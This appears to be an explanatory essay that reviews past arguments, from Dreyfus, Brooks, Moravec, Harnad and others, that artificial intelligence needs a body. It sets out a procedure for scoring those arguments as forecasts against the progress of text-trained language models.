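# Scoring the forecasts that artificial intelligence would need a body

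## Why some researchers thought intelligence needs a body

Some researchers thought that artificial intelligence (AI) needs a body, meaning that a machine can become generally intelligent only if it perceives and acts in the physical world. Philosophers were defending versions of this claim by the 1960s, and roboticists and cognitive scientists added their own over the next three decades. Most of them were arguing against a style of AI in which programmers wrote down symbols and rules for a computer to apply. Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, came later and learn mainly from text. They have become good at language, mathematics and programming with little or no experience of sensing and moving, so we can now check the old arguments as forecasts.

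### Intelligence as the handling of symbols

From the mid-1950s into the 1980s, most AI research was symbolic. A programmer chose symbols for things in some domain, such as BLOCK-A and TABLE, used them to state facts (BLOCK-A is on TABLE), and added rules for getting from some facts to others. The computer then searched for a chain of steps from the starting facts to a goal, using almost only information that a person had supplied.

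Newell and Simon, two founders of the field, justified this practice in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, the text of their 1975 Turing Award lecture. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds physical patterns (the symbols), joins them into larger expressions, and runs processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression "designates" an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. Their physical symbol system hypothesis was that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

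Newell and Simon used "necessary" to mean that anything with general intelligence, people included, would turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. "Sufficient" meant that any large enough symbol system could be organised to show general intelligence. "General" meant the scope of human action, so that in any real situation the system could behave in ways that suited its ends and the demands of its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity. They presented this as an empirical hypothesis that could be false. As evidence for it, they cited twenty years of working programs (for puzzles, games, scheduling, simple language and vision), computer models of how people solve problems, and the lack of any rival theory stated as precisely.

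The definition doesn't require eyes or hands. Newell and Simon recalled that in the early days of list processing, the programming technique that gave them their model of a symbol, colleagues kept asking where the data were, because there were only symbols that designated other symbols. Newell and Simon saw this as the new idea, though critics later treated much the same picture as the flaw. In his essay *Foundations of artificial intelligence*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh included among the field's deepest assumptions the view that one can study cognition without a body and without first settling how its symbols connect to the world.

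### What the symbolic programs could not do

Some of the sharpest criticism of symbolic AI came from its own researchers. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), John McCarthy, a founder of symbolic AI, wrote about expert systems, programs meant to hold a specialist's knowledge, which were then the field's commercial success. He called them "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond what their designers had planned for and usually gave no sign of having reached their limits.

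McCarthy's example was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. Each of its rules had a pattern and an action, and the program carried out the action if the pattern matched the facts collected so far. All its questions and recommendations were produced this way. Within its specialty, MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and as well as specialists. But if a user entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, the program recommended only two weeks of tetracycline. McCarthy noted that this would presumably kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then. MYCIN had entries for bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but none for illness or death.

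McCarthy thought MYCIN needed common sense, and that researchers should find ways to write it down formally. He did not conclude that MYCIN needed a body.

Even trivial facts proved awkward to write down in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of painting and moving an object. If a programmer states only that painting changes an object's colour and moving changes its position, the computer cannot infer that moving leaves the colour unchanged. With M actions and N properties, the programmer needs almost M × N extra statements about what does not change, so a modest world of 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000. Logicians have since found compact ways to express this, and that narrow problem is more or less solved.

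Philosophers saw a wider problem, which was how a robot could find the relevant facts without checking everything it had stored. A robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard must update its record of where the cup is, and of where any spoon in the cup is, but not of the room temperature. Relevance depends on context, such as whether the robot is making tea or cleaning the cupboard, so the programmer might write rules for recognising contexts. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, replied that the robot could recognise a context only by features it had already picked out as relevant in some broader context, and so on without end. He thought people avoid this regress because a skilled person in a familiar situation responds to what matters without consulting a list of facts. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart gave their diagnosis in 1988, writing that it was "simply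 false to assume that there must be a theory of every domain", in a passage that the later historical survey *Intelligence without Representation* reprints.

### Moravec's paradox

The weakness was visible in robots. Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute developed from 1966 to 1972, was the first mobile robot to reason about its actions, according to the Computer History Museum's *Shakey*. A large remote computer controlled it as it worked in a set of rooms with blocks and ramps. In *Shakey the robot*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) wrote that on a very good day, over a period of hours, it could plan and carry out a few moves between places and push some blocks.

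In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) stressed how much better computers were at reasoning than at controlling robots. He wrote that programs that only reasoned did their jobs about as well and as fast as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, often failed completely, and did much worse than a six-month-old child. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon University had two desk-sized computers that played grandmaster chess, but someone had to type in the moves, and the robotic machinery available for finding and moving the pieces was complicated and unreliable.

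This pattern is now known as Moravec's paradox: tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Moravec roughly estimated that the average computer of the time was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow reasoning such as chess or theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving. The last figure relied on extrapolating from the retina, one well-studied circuit, to the whole brain, so it is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. Moravec explained the pattern by evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become very efficient at it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are not very good at it, but they had seemed good because there was nothing to compare them with.

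Moravec's paradox is an observation about which abilities are difficult to build, and it doesn't establish whether the easy ones depend on the difficult ones. Moravec thought that robotics, building up from simple animal-like skills, would make the fastest progress on the hardest problems. Yet in the same essay he expected conventional AI to go on perfecting reasoning separately, with the two lines of work joining in the 2030s. The claim that reasoning needs a body requires a further argument, and different people offered different ones.

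### The critics who wanted a body

Rodney Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a reason from robotics in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). He called his approach nouvelle AI; others call it behaviour-based robotics. It was based on the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world, taking in all its knowledge through sensors and expressing all its goals through actuators. Symbolic AI had tried to give the machine a complete description of its surroundings to reason over. Brooks thought the description was unnecessary because "the world is its own best model", always up to date and complete in every detail if the robot senses it often enough. His robots ran on layers of simple behaviours (his subsumption architecture), each connecting sensing directly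 to movement.

Brooks supported this with a timeline. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago. By his dating, humans in roughly their present form go back 2.5 million years, and writing less than 5,000. Brooks inferred that language, reason and expert knowledge are all rather simple once a creature can move about and sense well enough to survive. He acknowledged that the same dates could mean that symbols were the key invention, that progress sped up once evolution had produced them, and that AI can start there. He replied that symbol-based mobile robots performed worse than physically grounded ones. That is fair evidence about robots but weaker evidence about machines that don't need to move around, and the timeline shows only the order in which one lineage acquired its abilities. Brooks also conceded that neither approach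 seemed close to general human-level intelligence.

A second line of criticism, called embodied cognition, developed in psychology, linguistics and philosophy. Its theories hold that thinking depends on having and using a body. Some proponents drew on the psychologist J. J. Gibson, who held that a moving animal picks up the information it needs from the changing pattern of light and does not have to infer it from poor data. Others drew on Maurice Merleau-Ponty and other philosophers who described experience as something a body has. The label now often covers a wider group of theories. In *4E Cognition*, Newen and Gallagher (2026) present the idea as four theses, that cognition is embodied, embedded, enacted and extended.

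These researchers hold different views, which lead to different forecasts about machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* sorts the field into three themes. "Conceptualization" is the claim that a creature's body limits the concepts it can acquire, so creatures with different bodies would understand their surroundings differently. "Replacement" is the proposal to drop symbols, representation and inference from the science of mind altogether. "Constitution" is the thesis that the body, and perhaps parts of the world, are literally parts of the thinking system. Conceptualization comes closest to a prediction about machines, since it implies that a system with no body should lack some concepts or have odd ones. The constitution thesis could be true of people and still leave open whether a system built differently could do the same tasks.

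Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon defended the symbolic approach in the early 1990s. They argued that existing symbolic systems already did well at tasks under time pressure in complex environments. They also argued that the robots and programs their critics admired were themselves symbol systems, and doubted that these could handle anything more complex.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

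The remaining argument concerns meaning, and it applies to text more directly than the others do. In his 1990 paper *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad imagined having to learn Chinese with only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each string of unfamiliar characters you looked up would be defined by more unfamiliar characters, and you could go on looking them up forever without learning what any of them meant.

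Harnad thought that learning Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would be difficult but possible for someone who already has a language. Cryptologists decipher dead languages with the help of a first language and their own experience of the world. He believed that learning Chinese this way as a first language would be impossible, and that a purely symbolic program is in that position. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols can mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to the people who read its output.

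Harnad rejected the usual reply that one need only connect the symbols to the world in the right way, say by attaching a camera, because he thought finding the right way was nearly the whole problem of cognition. In his proposal, a system first forms internal copies of what reaches its senses, which let it tell one horse from another. It then learns to filter those copies down to the features that distinguish horses from anything it might confuse with them, and the name "horse" attaches to the filter's output. He considered a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, a natural candidate for the filtering. Once "horse" and "stripes" are grounded this way, the system can learn "zebra" from words alone, as "horse" plus "stripes", and could recognise a zebra at first sight.

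So Harnad required sensory contact only for a basic stock of words, which could then be combined to ground the rest of the language. He also proposed a behavioural test of whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. He admitted that passing would not guarantee subjective meaning, but he thought it was as close as anyone could get.

### How a language model is trained

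A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple numerical units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Training begins with random weights and a huge collection of text, which software has split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 if *p* was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody programs in rules or definitions, but many things help to lower the penalty, including grammar, arithmetic, and some record of what usually happens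 to a glass when a character in a story drops it.

The resulting network continues text. Developers next train it to follow instructions, using sample answers and human ratings. They then apply reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) to tasks with checkable answers. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a piece of software. An automatic checker compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The model can now go beyond imitating human writers and find methods that none of them wrote down. The feedback still comes from a program, not from handling physical objects.

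The programs these critics attacked had hand-written knowledge and no body. Either could have caused their failure, which is partly why McCarthy and Brooks could look at much the same record and propose opposite remedies. A model trained on text alone separates the two, because its knowledge is learned but it still has no body. It has only the typed input and output that Brooks had dismissed as not physically grounded. It is also close to the case Harnad thought impossible, learning a first language from symbols, although it learns from far more text than a dictionary contains. The model is a neural network of the general kind he wanted, but attached to text instead of to the senses. In 1990 Harnad wrote, fairly, that neither symbolic programs nor neural networks had gone much beyond toy tasks.

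A model receives the products of sensorimotor experience (what one learns by sensing the world and moving in it) at second hand, because people with bodies wrote its text and described much of what they saw and did. One could raise this as an objection, but people with bodies also wrote the Chinese dictionary in Harnad's example, and he did not think this would help the learner.

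## Collecting the forecasts in their authors' words

To score the old arguments as forecasts, we need their exact wording, because a single word can let a forecaster deny having made a prediction, as Hubert Dreyfus once did. He had written that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". While his next paper was in press, he played a program by Richard Greenblatt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and lost. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with his sentence as the only comment. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the MIT mathematician and AI researcher Papert (1968) recalled that Dreyfus complained of being misquoted, saying he had stated a fact about existing programs and had not made a prediction. Papert asked whether Dreyfus would say the same of his broader claims if a digital computer behaved intelligently the next day.

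A forecast's wording and date matter, and so do how strongly the author put the claim and what kind of machine the author had in mind. Several of these authors were writing mainly about programs with hand-written rules, which language models are not.

### Dreyfus on the role of the body

Doubts of this kind are older than AI as a field. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, found one in a paper that Alan Turing wrote in 1947 or 1948. Turing thought that one could build a thinking machine by imitating a person part by part, with television cameras, microphones and loudspeakers, but that this would be a tremendous undertaking. He preferred to start with games and code-breaking, which need little contact with the outside world. He thought learning languages was less promising because it seemed "to depend rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible". Turing was judging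 what was practical, and he hedged with "seems", but he did predict that a machine without senses would have trouble learning language.

Dreyfus published *Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent* in 1967. In a passage that Papert quoted, Dreyfus granted that at least one information-processing device, the brain, behaves intelligently. But he argued that such behaviour "cannot be exhibited by a certain kind of computer", namely the digital computer, the only fast all-purpose kind that anyone knew how to design. Nothing he wrote later was as sweeping. The claim covers today's language models because they run on digital computers.

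Dreyfus set out the argument at length in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), starting from how people recognise things. If you reach for water and get milk by mistake, the first sip tastes of neither, and you want to spit it out. Once you realise it is milk, you can tell whether it is fresh or sour. Dreyfus inferred that people start from a vague expectation of the whole and use it to make sense of the parts.

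He then argued that this expectation belongs to the body. To feel that a cloth is silk, you have to move your hand in a certain way and be ready for certain sensations. You can also recognise a rough surface with your hands, your feet or your eyes, without comparing one list of features with another. A digital computer, he said, must take in each piece of information explicitly or not at all, so it has to build the whole up from the details. He concluded that pattern recognition is "a bodily skill basic to all intelligent behavior", and that the possibility of AI depends on "whether there can be an artificial embodied agent".

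Here Dreyfus claimed outright that a body is necessary, but the claim covered fewer machines than it had in 1967. He was now writing about "heuristically programmed" digital computers, which follow rules of thumb supplied by a programmer. He thought that giving such a computer wheels and arms would not help. But he saw no reason in principle why someone could not build an artificial embodied agent from components sufficiently like those of a human being, so the body he had in mind was one that works rather like ours.

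In the same chapter, Dreyfus wrote that no one knew how to begin building a machine that takes dictation and types it out, and that "further progress is unlikely". He reasoned that listeners hear the same sound waves as different units of speech, depending on the meaning they expect. Phones now take dictation. He was right that context matters in hearing speech, but it did not follow that a machine needs a body to use context.

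Dreyfus defended his position against a reviewer in a letter to the *New York Review of Books*. He conceded that AI's failures up to that point did not prove intelligent machines impossible. But he argued that the burden was on the optimists to show how the human context of thought could "either be ignored or programmed". He did not mention the possibility of a machine learning this context.

### Dreyfus on learning from books

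*What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992), published twenty years after the first edition, has a long new introduction that treats the dispute over symbolic AI as history. The introduction contains his shortest statement of the forecast, "my claim that an intelligence needs a body". In it he also acknowledged that the failure of symbolic AI did not show it to be impossible, since nobody had proved that, though he saw no reason to think it could ever succeed.

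The remark about needing a body came up in an argument about learning from text, which makes it unusually relevant to language models. Douglas Lenat was leading Cyc, a ten-year project to write down the facts that everybody takes for granted, and gave it a 60 percent chance of success. In a television programme that set him against Dreyfus, the example used against Dreyfus was Madeleine, a patient described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth, used a wheelchair and could not read braille with her hands, yet she had acquired common sense from books read to her.

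Dreyfus replied that Madeleine was nothing like a computer. She had feelings, a body with an inside and an outside that could move through the world with help, and great skill in talking with people, so she could imagine herself in the situations the books described. He thought the objection overlooked the possibility that people can get common sense from books only because they already have bodily skills and an imagination.

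This is the closest Dreyfus came to a forecast about learning from text, and he raised it only as a possibility. The reply is fair, because a person who cannot see or use her hands still has most of a body, and her case therefore shows little about a learner without a body.

Dreyfus was less guarded about single sentences. Lenat had offered the example "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Readers take "it" to mean the dog, but they would take it to mean the window if the second sentence were "She smashed it" or "She pressed her nose up against it." Dreyfus thought we have to be able to imagine feeling and doing things to organise the knowledge we need to understand typical sentences. If this is also true of machines, a program without a body should be bad at working out what such pronouns refer to, and we can test that by typing in questions.

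Dreyfus also considered machines that learn, and welcomed neural networks as an alternative to symbolic AI. He accepted that a computer simulating a neural network does not count as a symbol system, so he no longer saw the digital computer itself as the obstacle, as he had in 1967. But he doubted that networks would generalise as people do, and wrote that a network might need the size, architecture and initial connections of a human brain to do so. He thought it likely that the approach was "merely getting its deserved chance to fail".

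Dreyfus was kinder to reinforcement learning, which he called a small step in the right direction. A backgammon program had by then reached the level of a good human tournament player by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself. But he still saw obstacles. Nobody knew how to make a program pick out the relevant features of a new situation, and the brain could gather statistics on a scale he thought far beyond any foreseeable computer. Reward was also a problem, because the rules of a game define what counts as winning, but in everyday life people rely on needs and emotions, which may depend on "a biological body socialized into a culture".

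Dreyfus judged substantial progress in this direction "highly unlikely" in the foreseeable future. This is a statement of probability, and much of the support for it is unrelated to bodies. If the trouble was partly that computers were too small, larger computers might remove it.

### Moravec and Brooks

Moravec's forecast in his book *Mind Children* (1988) was milder than Dreyfus's forecasts. He expected, as he would again in his 1991 essay, that robotics and reasoning programs would combine, with robotics supplying the practical competence and common sense that the programs lacked. A program could therefore become good at reasoning by itself, and would need that competence and common sense only to become fully intelligent.

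A stronger claim appears in the 1990 paper that set out Brooks's physical grounding hypothesis. Brooks credited Moravec with arguing that mobility, acute vision and the ability to carry out survival tasks in changing surroundings provide "a necessary basis for the development of true intelligence". Brooks had made the same claim himself, beginning with "I believe", in an essay dating from 1987. Both versions include the word "true", so a defender can always reply that whatever a machine has achieved is not true intelligence.

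Brooks hypothesized that to build an intelligent system, "it is necessary to have its representations grounded in the physical world". This is broader in one respect than Dreyfus's claim about programs with hand-written rules, because it applies to any system whose only contact with the world is typed input and output, however the system acquired its knowledge.

Brooks's argument was narrower than the hypothesis, though. He wrote that without careful physical grounding, any symbolic representation will be mismatched to its sensors and actuators. That is a good reason to build a robot's concepts up from its sensors, but it doesn't apply to a machine that has neither sensors nor actuators. Such a machine requires a different argument, and Brooks offered one based on the order in which evolution produced animal and human abilities.

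He also acknowledged how little he had shown. He wrote that his hypothesis, like Newell and Simon's, was empirical. Symbolic AI had produced sophisticated reasoning in simplified settings, while his group had produced simple behaviour in messy ones. Each side could only hope that its methods would extend to what the other did well. He thought the approaches looked somewhat complementary, but set aside the question of whether to combine them.

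A year later Brooks was less accommodating. Some researchers had begun to put symbolic reasoning on top of a layer that reacted directly to the surroundings, and he thought this only postponed the reasoning system's limitations a little. He also held that the conventions of traditional AI "cannot account for large aspects of what goes into intelligence". This is a different kind of claim from the physical grounding hypothesis, since traditional AI might miss those aspects and still get the rest right.

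How much it left out depends on the definition of intelligence. Brooks declined to define intelligence formally and settled for "the sort of stuff that humans do, pretty much all the time". He added that most of what people do each day is routine and involves little problem-solving or planning. By that definition, a machine that can prove theorems but can't clear a table lacks a good deal of intelligence.

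The same paper defines situatedness and embodiment separately, though people often confuse them. A robot is situated if it deals with the here and now of the world rather than with abstract descriptions of it. It is embodied if it has a body and experiences the world directly, so that its actions immediately affect its own sensations. Brooks wanted robots to be both. But a program that works inside a computer system, issuing commands and reading the results, is arguably situated without being embodied, so its success would not refute a forecast that situatedness is necessary.

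### Harnad and the route from the ground up

Harnad wrote in 1990 that, if his paper's arguments about grounding are valid, there is "only one viable route from sense to symbols: from the ground up". He was rejecting the expectation that symbolic approaches working downwards would somehow meet sensory approaches working upwards, which is very close to what Moravec expected. Both wanted to build from the bottom up, but their forecasts were incompatible. If Moravec was right, engineers can develop a reasoning program separately and connect it to a robot later, whereas Harnad thought a symbol system developed separately could not just be plugged in.

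Read literally, Harnad's line is about how to get from sensing to symbols, not how well a machine might do if it never starts from sensing. His main concern was meaning, and to make the point he borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined himself answering questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters. Searle assumes that his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he still understands no Chinese. Because the thought experiment assumes good answers, Harnad couldn't also use it to predict bad ones.

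Elsewhere in the paper, Harnad more cautiously linked grounding to performance. He wrote that the lack of grounding "may be responsible for the limited extent of its success to date", where "its" refers to symbolic AI. This is the part of his argument that evidence about ability can bear on.

Harnad's argument also has a specific target, the symbol system, which he defined by eight conditions. In brief, such a system manipulates tokens by explicit rules based only on their shapes, the tokens combine into larger expressions, and someone can systematically assign a meaning to the whole. He held that neural networks fail some of these conditions, so a language model falls outside his stated target. A reader could still extend the argument to language models, because the dictionary example needs only a learner whose symbols lead to nothing but more symbols, whether the learner follows rules or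 adjusts connections. Harnad's 1990 paper doesn't make this extension.

### Pfeifer and Bongard, and the popular version

Rolf Pfeifer and Josh Bongard gave the later robotics version in *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think* (2006). Their main thesis, that the body both constrains thought and makes it possible, is about how minds work and sets no limit on machines. They also took embodiment to mean that intelligence always requires a body. No test score could count against this forecast, the strongest-sounding of all, because it was partly a decision about words. They ascribed intelligence only to physical systems that one can observe interacting with their surroundings.

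Popular versions reduce these positions to something like "disembodied systems will never be intelligent". In a typical example, the publisher Penguin Random House calls Dreyfus's book a manifesto on "the inherent inability of disembodied machines to mimic higher mental functions". "Inherent" overstates Dreyfus's claim, since he admitted he had no proof of impossibility. "Disembodied" is also inaccurate, because in 1972 he expected rule-following computers with wheels and arms to fail too.

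"Higher mental functions" is even further from what Dreyfus wrote. He wrote that computers could deal brilliantly with abstract logical relations but had trouble with language and with abilities we share with animals, such as recognising patterns. He did suspect that the higher forms of intelligence depend on the lower ones, but he introduced the idea as a question beginning "what if".

The popular version fits some of the texts. Dreyfus was about as categorical in 1967, and so was Brooks when he stated his hypothesis, before he called it empirical. The popular version fits Moravec badly, because he expected reasoning programs to contribute half of the eventual machine. It fits Harnad only if "intelligent" means that the machine's symbols have meaning for the machine itself.

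### Those who disagreed at the time

Papert wrote the angriest reply to Dreyfus. He said he was interested only in how bad Dreyfus's arguments were, not in whether the conclusions were true. His memo therefore contains few forecasts to compare with the others, though several of its objections still hold.

Papert objected to Dreyfus's use of introspection. Dreyfus had argued from what it is like to recognise a melody or play table tennis, and had suggested that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough for the game. Papert answered that whether a given arm can intercept a ball is a routine problem in control engineering, to which the philosophers Dreyfus cited "simply cannot be relevant". We can't learn how a machine must do something from our impression of how we get the same result. We can't learn much about our brains that way either. When we look at a clear blue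 sky, for example, we see no trace of the separate cells in the retina.

Papert also objected to Dreyfus's standard of comparison. Dreyfus had used the example of betting on a horse race, where almost anything might matter. The horse could be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey could have just had a fight with the owner. A machine can't examine endlessly many facts, and Dreyfus argued that if it leaves some out, it will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert agreed, but pointed out that the same is true of people. Anyone who isn't superhumanly quick and well informed will sometimes do worse than somebody else. He accused Dreyfus of proving that machines can't have superhuman, infallible intelligence and then applying the result to ordinary intelligence.

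Papert also noticed that Dreyfus never discussed the size of computers. Even if the early failures showed that some tasks were beyond the machines of the day, they left open whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. Papert wrote that Dreyfus's theory of computation took account of no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Later events have supported this objection best, since much of the ability of today's models comes from their scale. It is less damaging to Dreyfus's position in 1992, because by then he did discuss scale, though he guessed wrongly about how far computers would grow.

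Kirsh objected to Brooks on different grounds in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991). He accepted that a creature can do a surprising amount without concepts if its senses are tuned to the features that matter for its tasks. But he thought such a creature would reach a limit, because some kinds of perception, learning and control either require concepts or become much easier with them. He doubted that Brooks's robots could progress from insect-like behaviour to thought, and he could be right about that even if a thinking machine does need a body.

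Oren Etzioni came closest to making a rival forecast. In *Intelligence without Robots* (1993) he accepted Brooks's demand for complete agents in real environments but denied that the environment had to be physical. Operating systems and databases are also real environments, because they change without warning, some of their information is hidden, and mistaken commands have consequences. Etzioni proposed building "softbots", software robots that issue commands and read the results, and his group was developing one for Unix. He argued that this would be cheaper than robotics and would let researchers avoid problems with cameras and motors that he considered peripheral to AI.

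Etzioni mainly claimed that researchers didn't need robotics to study intelligence, which doesn't strictly imply that a softbot could become generally intelligent. He and Brooks agreed that a system must act and observe the results, but disagreed about whether acting on files through commands was enough. That disagreement has since become testable, because much of what current models do is act through computer tools.

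### Restatements since 2023

Even after the success of language models, Giuseppe Paolo, Jonas Gonzalez-Billandon and Balázs Kégl, in *A Call for Embodied AI* (2024), proposed embodied AI as the next fundamental step towards artificial general intelligence. They contrasted it with language models, which learn from a fixed set of data, and named perception, action, memory and learning as the essential components of an embodied agent. As the title suggests, this is mainly a recommendation, and one can accept embodied AI as a sensible next step while still thinking there are other ways to reach general intelligence.

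A January 2026 paper on NeuroAI, the field that joins neuroscience and AI, uses firmer wording. It hypothesises that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, and it distinguishes "simulated" from "actual" general intelligence. Calling the claim a hypothesis is as modest as Brooks was in 1990, but the distinction makes it harder to test, because a model that did everything people can do through a computer might still count as a simulation. Evidence about ability can't settle the question unless someone names a task that only actual general intelligence can perform.

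Another 2026 paper, in *Neuron*, focuses on internal embodiment, meaning a body's internal states rather than its contact with things outside. Dreyfus had raised a similar point about needs and emotions in 1992. This focus changes what would satisfy the critics, because a robot with good cameras and hands could still lack anything comparable to hunger or fatigue.

The table gives the main forecasts in order of date. Words in quotation marks are the authors' own.

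| Author and date | Wording | Strength | Kind of machine in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, about 1948, as quoted by Brooks | Learning languages seems "to depend rather too much on sense organs and locomotion" | Tentative; about what was feasible | A machine without senses or movement |
| Dreyfus, 1967, as quoted by Papert | Intelligent behaviour "cannot be exhibited by a certain kind of computer" | Categorical | Any digital computer |
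| Dreyfus, 1972 | AI depends on "whether there can be an artificial embodied agent" | Categorical, but allows a machine with human-like components | Digital computers following programmed rules, including robots |
| Moravec, 1988 | Full intelligence will come from joining robotics with reasoning programs | Confident; about the likely path | Reasoning programs without practical competence |
| Brooks, 1990 | "it is necessary to have its representations grounded in the physical world" | Categorical, then described as empirical | Any system without sensors and actuators |
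| Harnad, 1990 | "only one viable route from sense to symbols" | Conditional on his argument; mainly about meaning | Purely symbolic systems |
| Brooks, 1991 | Its conventions "cannot account for large aspects of what goes into intelligence" | Firm, but partial | Traditional symbolic AI |
| Dreyfus, 1992 | "an intelligence needs a body" | Firm on symbolic AI; "highly unlikely" for brain-inspired learning | Symbolic AI, with doubts about neural networks and reinforcement learning |
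| Pfeifer and Bongard, 2006 | Intelligence always requires a body | Categorical, partly by definition | Anything that is not a physical agent |
| Paolo and colleagues, 2024 | Embodied AI is the next fundamental step towards general intelligence | A recommendation | Language models and other systems that learn from fixed data |
| NeuroAI paper, January 2026 | Embodiment is necessary for "actual" general intelligence | A hypothesis | Current AI without a body |

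## Turning a philosophical claim into one that can be scored

None of these critics gave a numerical probability, few gave a date, and hardly any named an observation that would prove them wrong. We can still score most of their claims, because anyone who says that a machine needs a body, or can never do something, has ruled out some futures. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, counted every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, including claims that something is impossible. They compared such claims to the law of conservation of energy, which predicts that no perpetual motion machine will ever work. By this standard, Dreyfus made predictions even if he didn't intend to.

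The procedure has six steps:

1. Copy the forecaster's words and their date, and set aside anything the forecaster said later about what they meant.
2. Decide what kind of claim it is, since this determines which evidence can count.
3. Write down which machines it covers and what its main terms mean. If a term has two reasonable meanings, write two statements.
4. Fix the resolution criterion, which is the observation that would settle whether the forecast was right.
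5. Ask several people to compare the evidence with the criterion separately and give a verdict.
6. Put the opposing camp's forecasts through the same steps.

### Four kinds of claim

A necessity claim has the form "every system that has X has a body", so one system that has X but no body refutes it. A robot that has X doesn't confirm it, because people who think bodies are optional also expect such robots.

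A "never" claim is that no machine of a certain kind will ever do a certain thing. It can be refuted at any time but never confirmed. A claim that a body is necessary implies that machines without bodies will never do the thing, and adds that the lack of a body is the reason. If machines without bodies fell short only because computers were too small, the "never" would remain unrefuted, but this would not be evidence that the machines needed bodies.

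A sufficiency claim, which Armstrong and colleagues call a plan, is a claim that a certain route will lead to the goal. One success proves the claim, but failure so far proves little, because its defenders can always ask for more time. A commenter on *AI prediction case study 2*, an online version of their study of Dreyfus, noted that "never" is testable but "ever" isn't.

A prediction can be clearly scored as right or wrong only if it has a date. In 1964 Isaac Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and anyone could check this in 2014.

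| Kind of claim | Example | What would refute it | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Dreyfus, 1992: "an intelligence needs a body" | One generally intelligent system without a body | No observation |
| Never | Dreyfus, 1967: digital computers cannot behave intelligently | One digital computer that does | No observation |
| Sufficiency | Newell and Simon: people can organise a large enough symbol system to show general intelligence | No observation, unless the claim has a deadline | One such system |
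| Dated goal | Moravec, 1991: robotics and reasoning programs will join in the 2030s | The 2030s ending without it | The event, on time |

### Restating a claim fairly

Philosophical arguments often need restating before anyone can test them. Armstrong and colleagues recommend looking for the most reasonable falsifiable version. They warn against exaggerating an opponent's claim to make it easy to refute, or weakening a favoured claim to keep it safe from refutation.

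They tried this on Searle's Chinese room, which seems to predict nothing because Searle assumes that the machine's answers are perfect. They drew three predictions from the intuitions around the argument. The first was that philosophical progress on the gap between handling symbols and understanding them might help people design better AI. The second was that symbolic AI would not succeed, because its researchers credited simple programs with understanding. The third was that a project using brain-like components would be more likely to succeed than one that copied the mind's functions in ordinary software.

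Armstrong and colleagues judged the first two predictions correct and thought it too early to judge the third. The first verdict looks generous. Their evidence was that the field had moved away from symbolic AI, which supports the second prediction but doesn't show whether philosophy helped. The third prediction depends on an assumption they added themselves, that simulating understanding is harder than having it. A scorer who extracts a prediction in this way should say so, and if it fails, that should count less against the author than if the author had written it.

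### Fixing the criterion when the outcome is known

Writing a clear criterion is hard even before the event. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that the forecasting platform Metaculus has had to annul about 8 percent of its questions. Their own system, built from AI agents, wrote 14,073 questions and kept only 1,499 after checking for ambiguity, duplicates and other faults. They estimated that about 4 percent of these still needed annulling.

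Someone scoring a forecast from 1972 or 1990 also knows much of what happened next, and can easily, without noticing, choose a criterion that gives the expected answer. Armstrong and colleagues advise judging a claim by what people knew when it appeared. They also advise ignoring the author's later clarifications, because people tend to misremember their own failed predictions as correct.

The best protection is to take the criterion from a text written at the time. Dreyfus supplied one with his sentences about Mary and the dog in the window, and Harnad supplied another with his behavioural test of grounding. If the author left no criterion, we can ask whether both the author and an opponent would have accepted the proposed one on the day of publication. Armstrong and colleagues suggest also checking whether the verdict would change if someone quite different, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury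 or Warren Buffett, had written the prediction, since a change would mean the scorer was judging the person.

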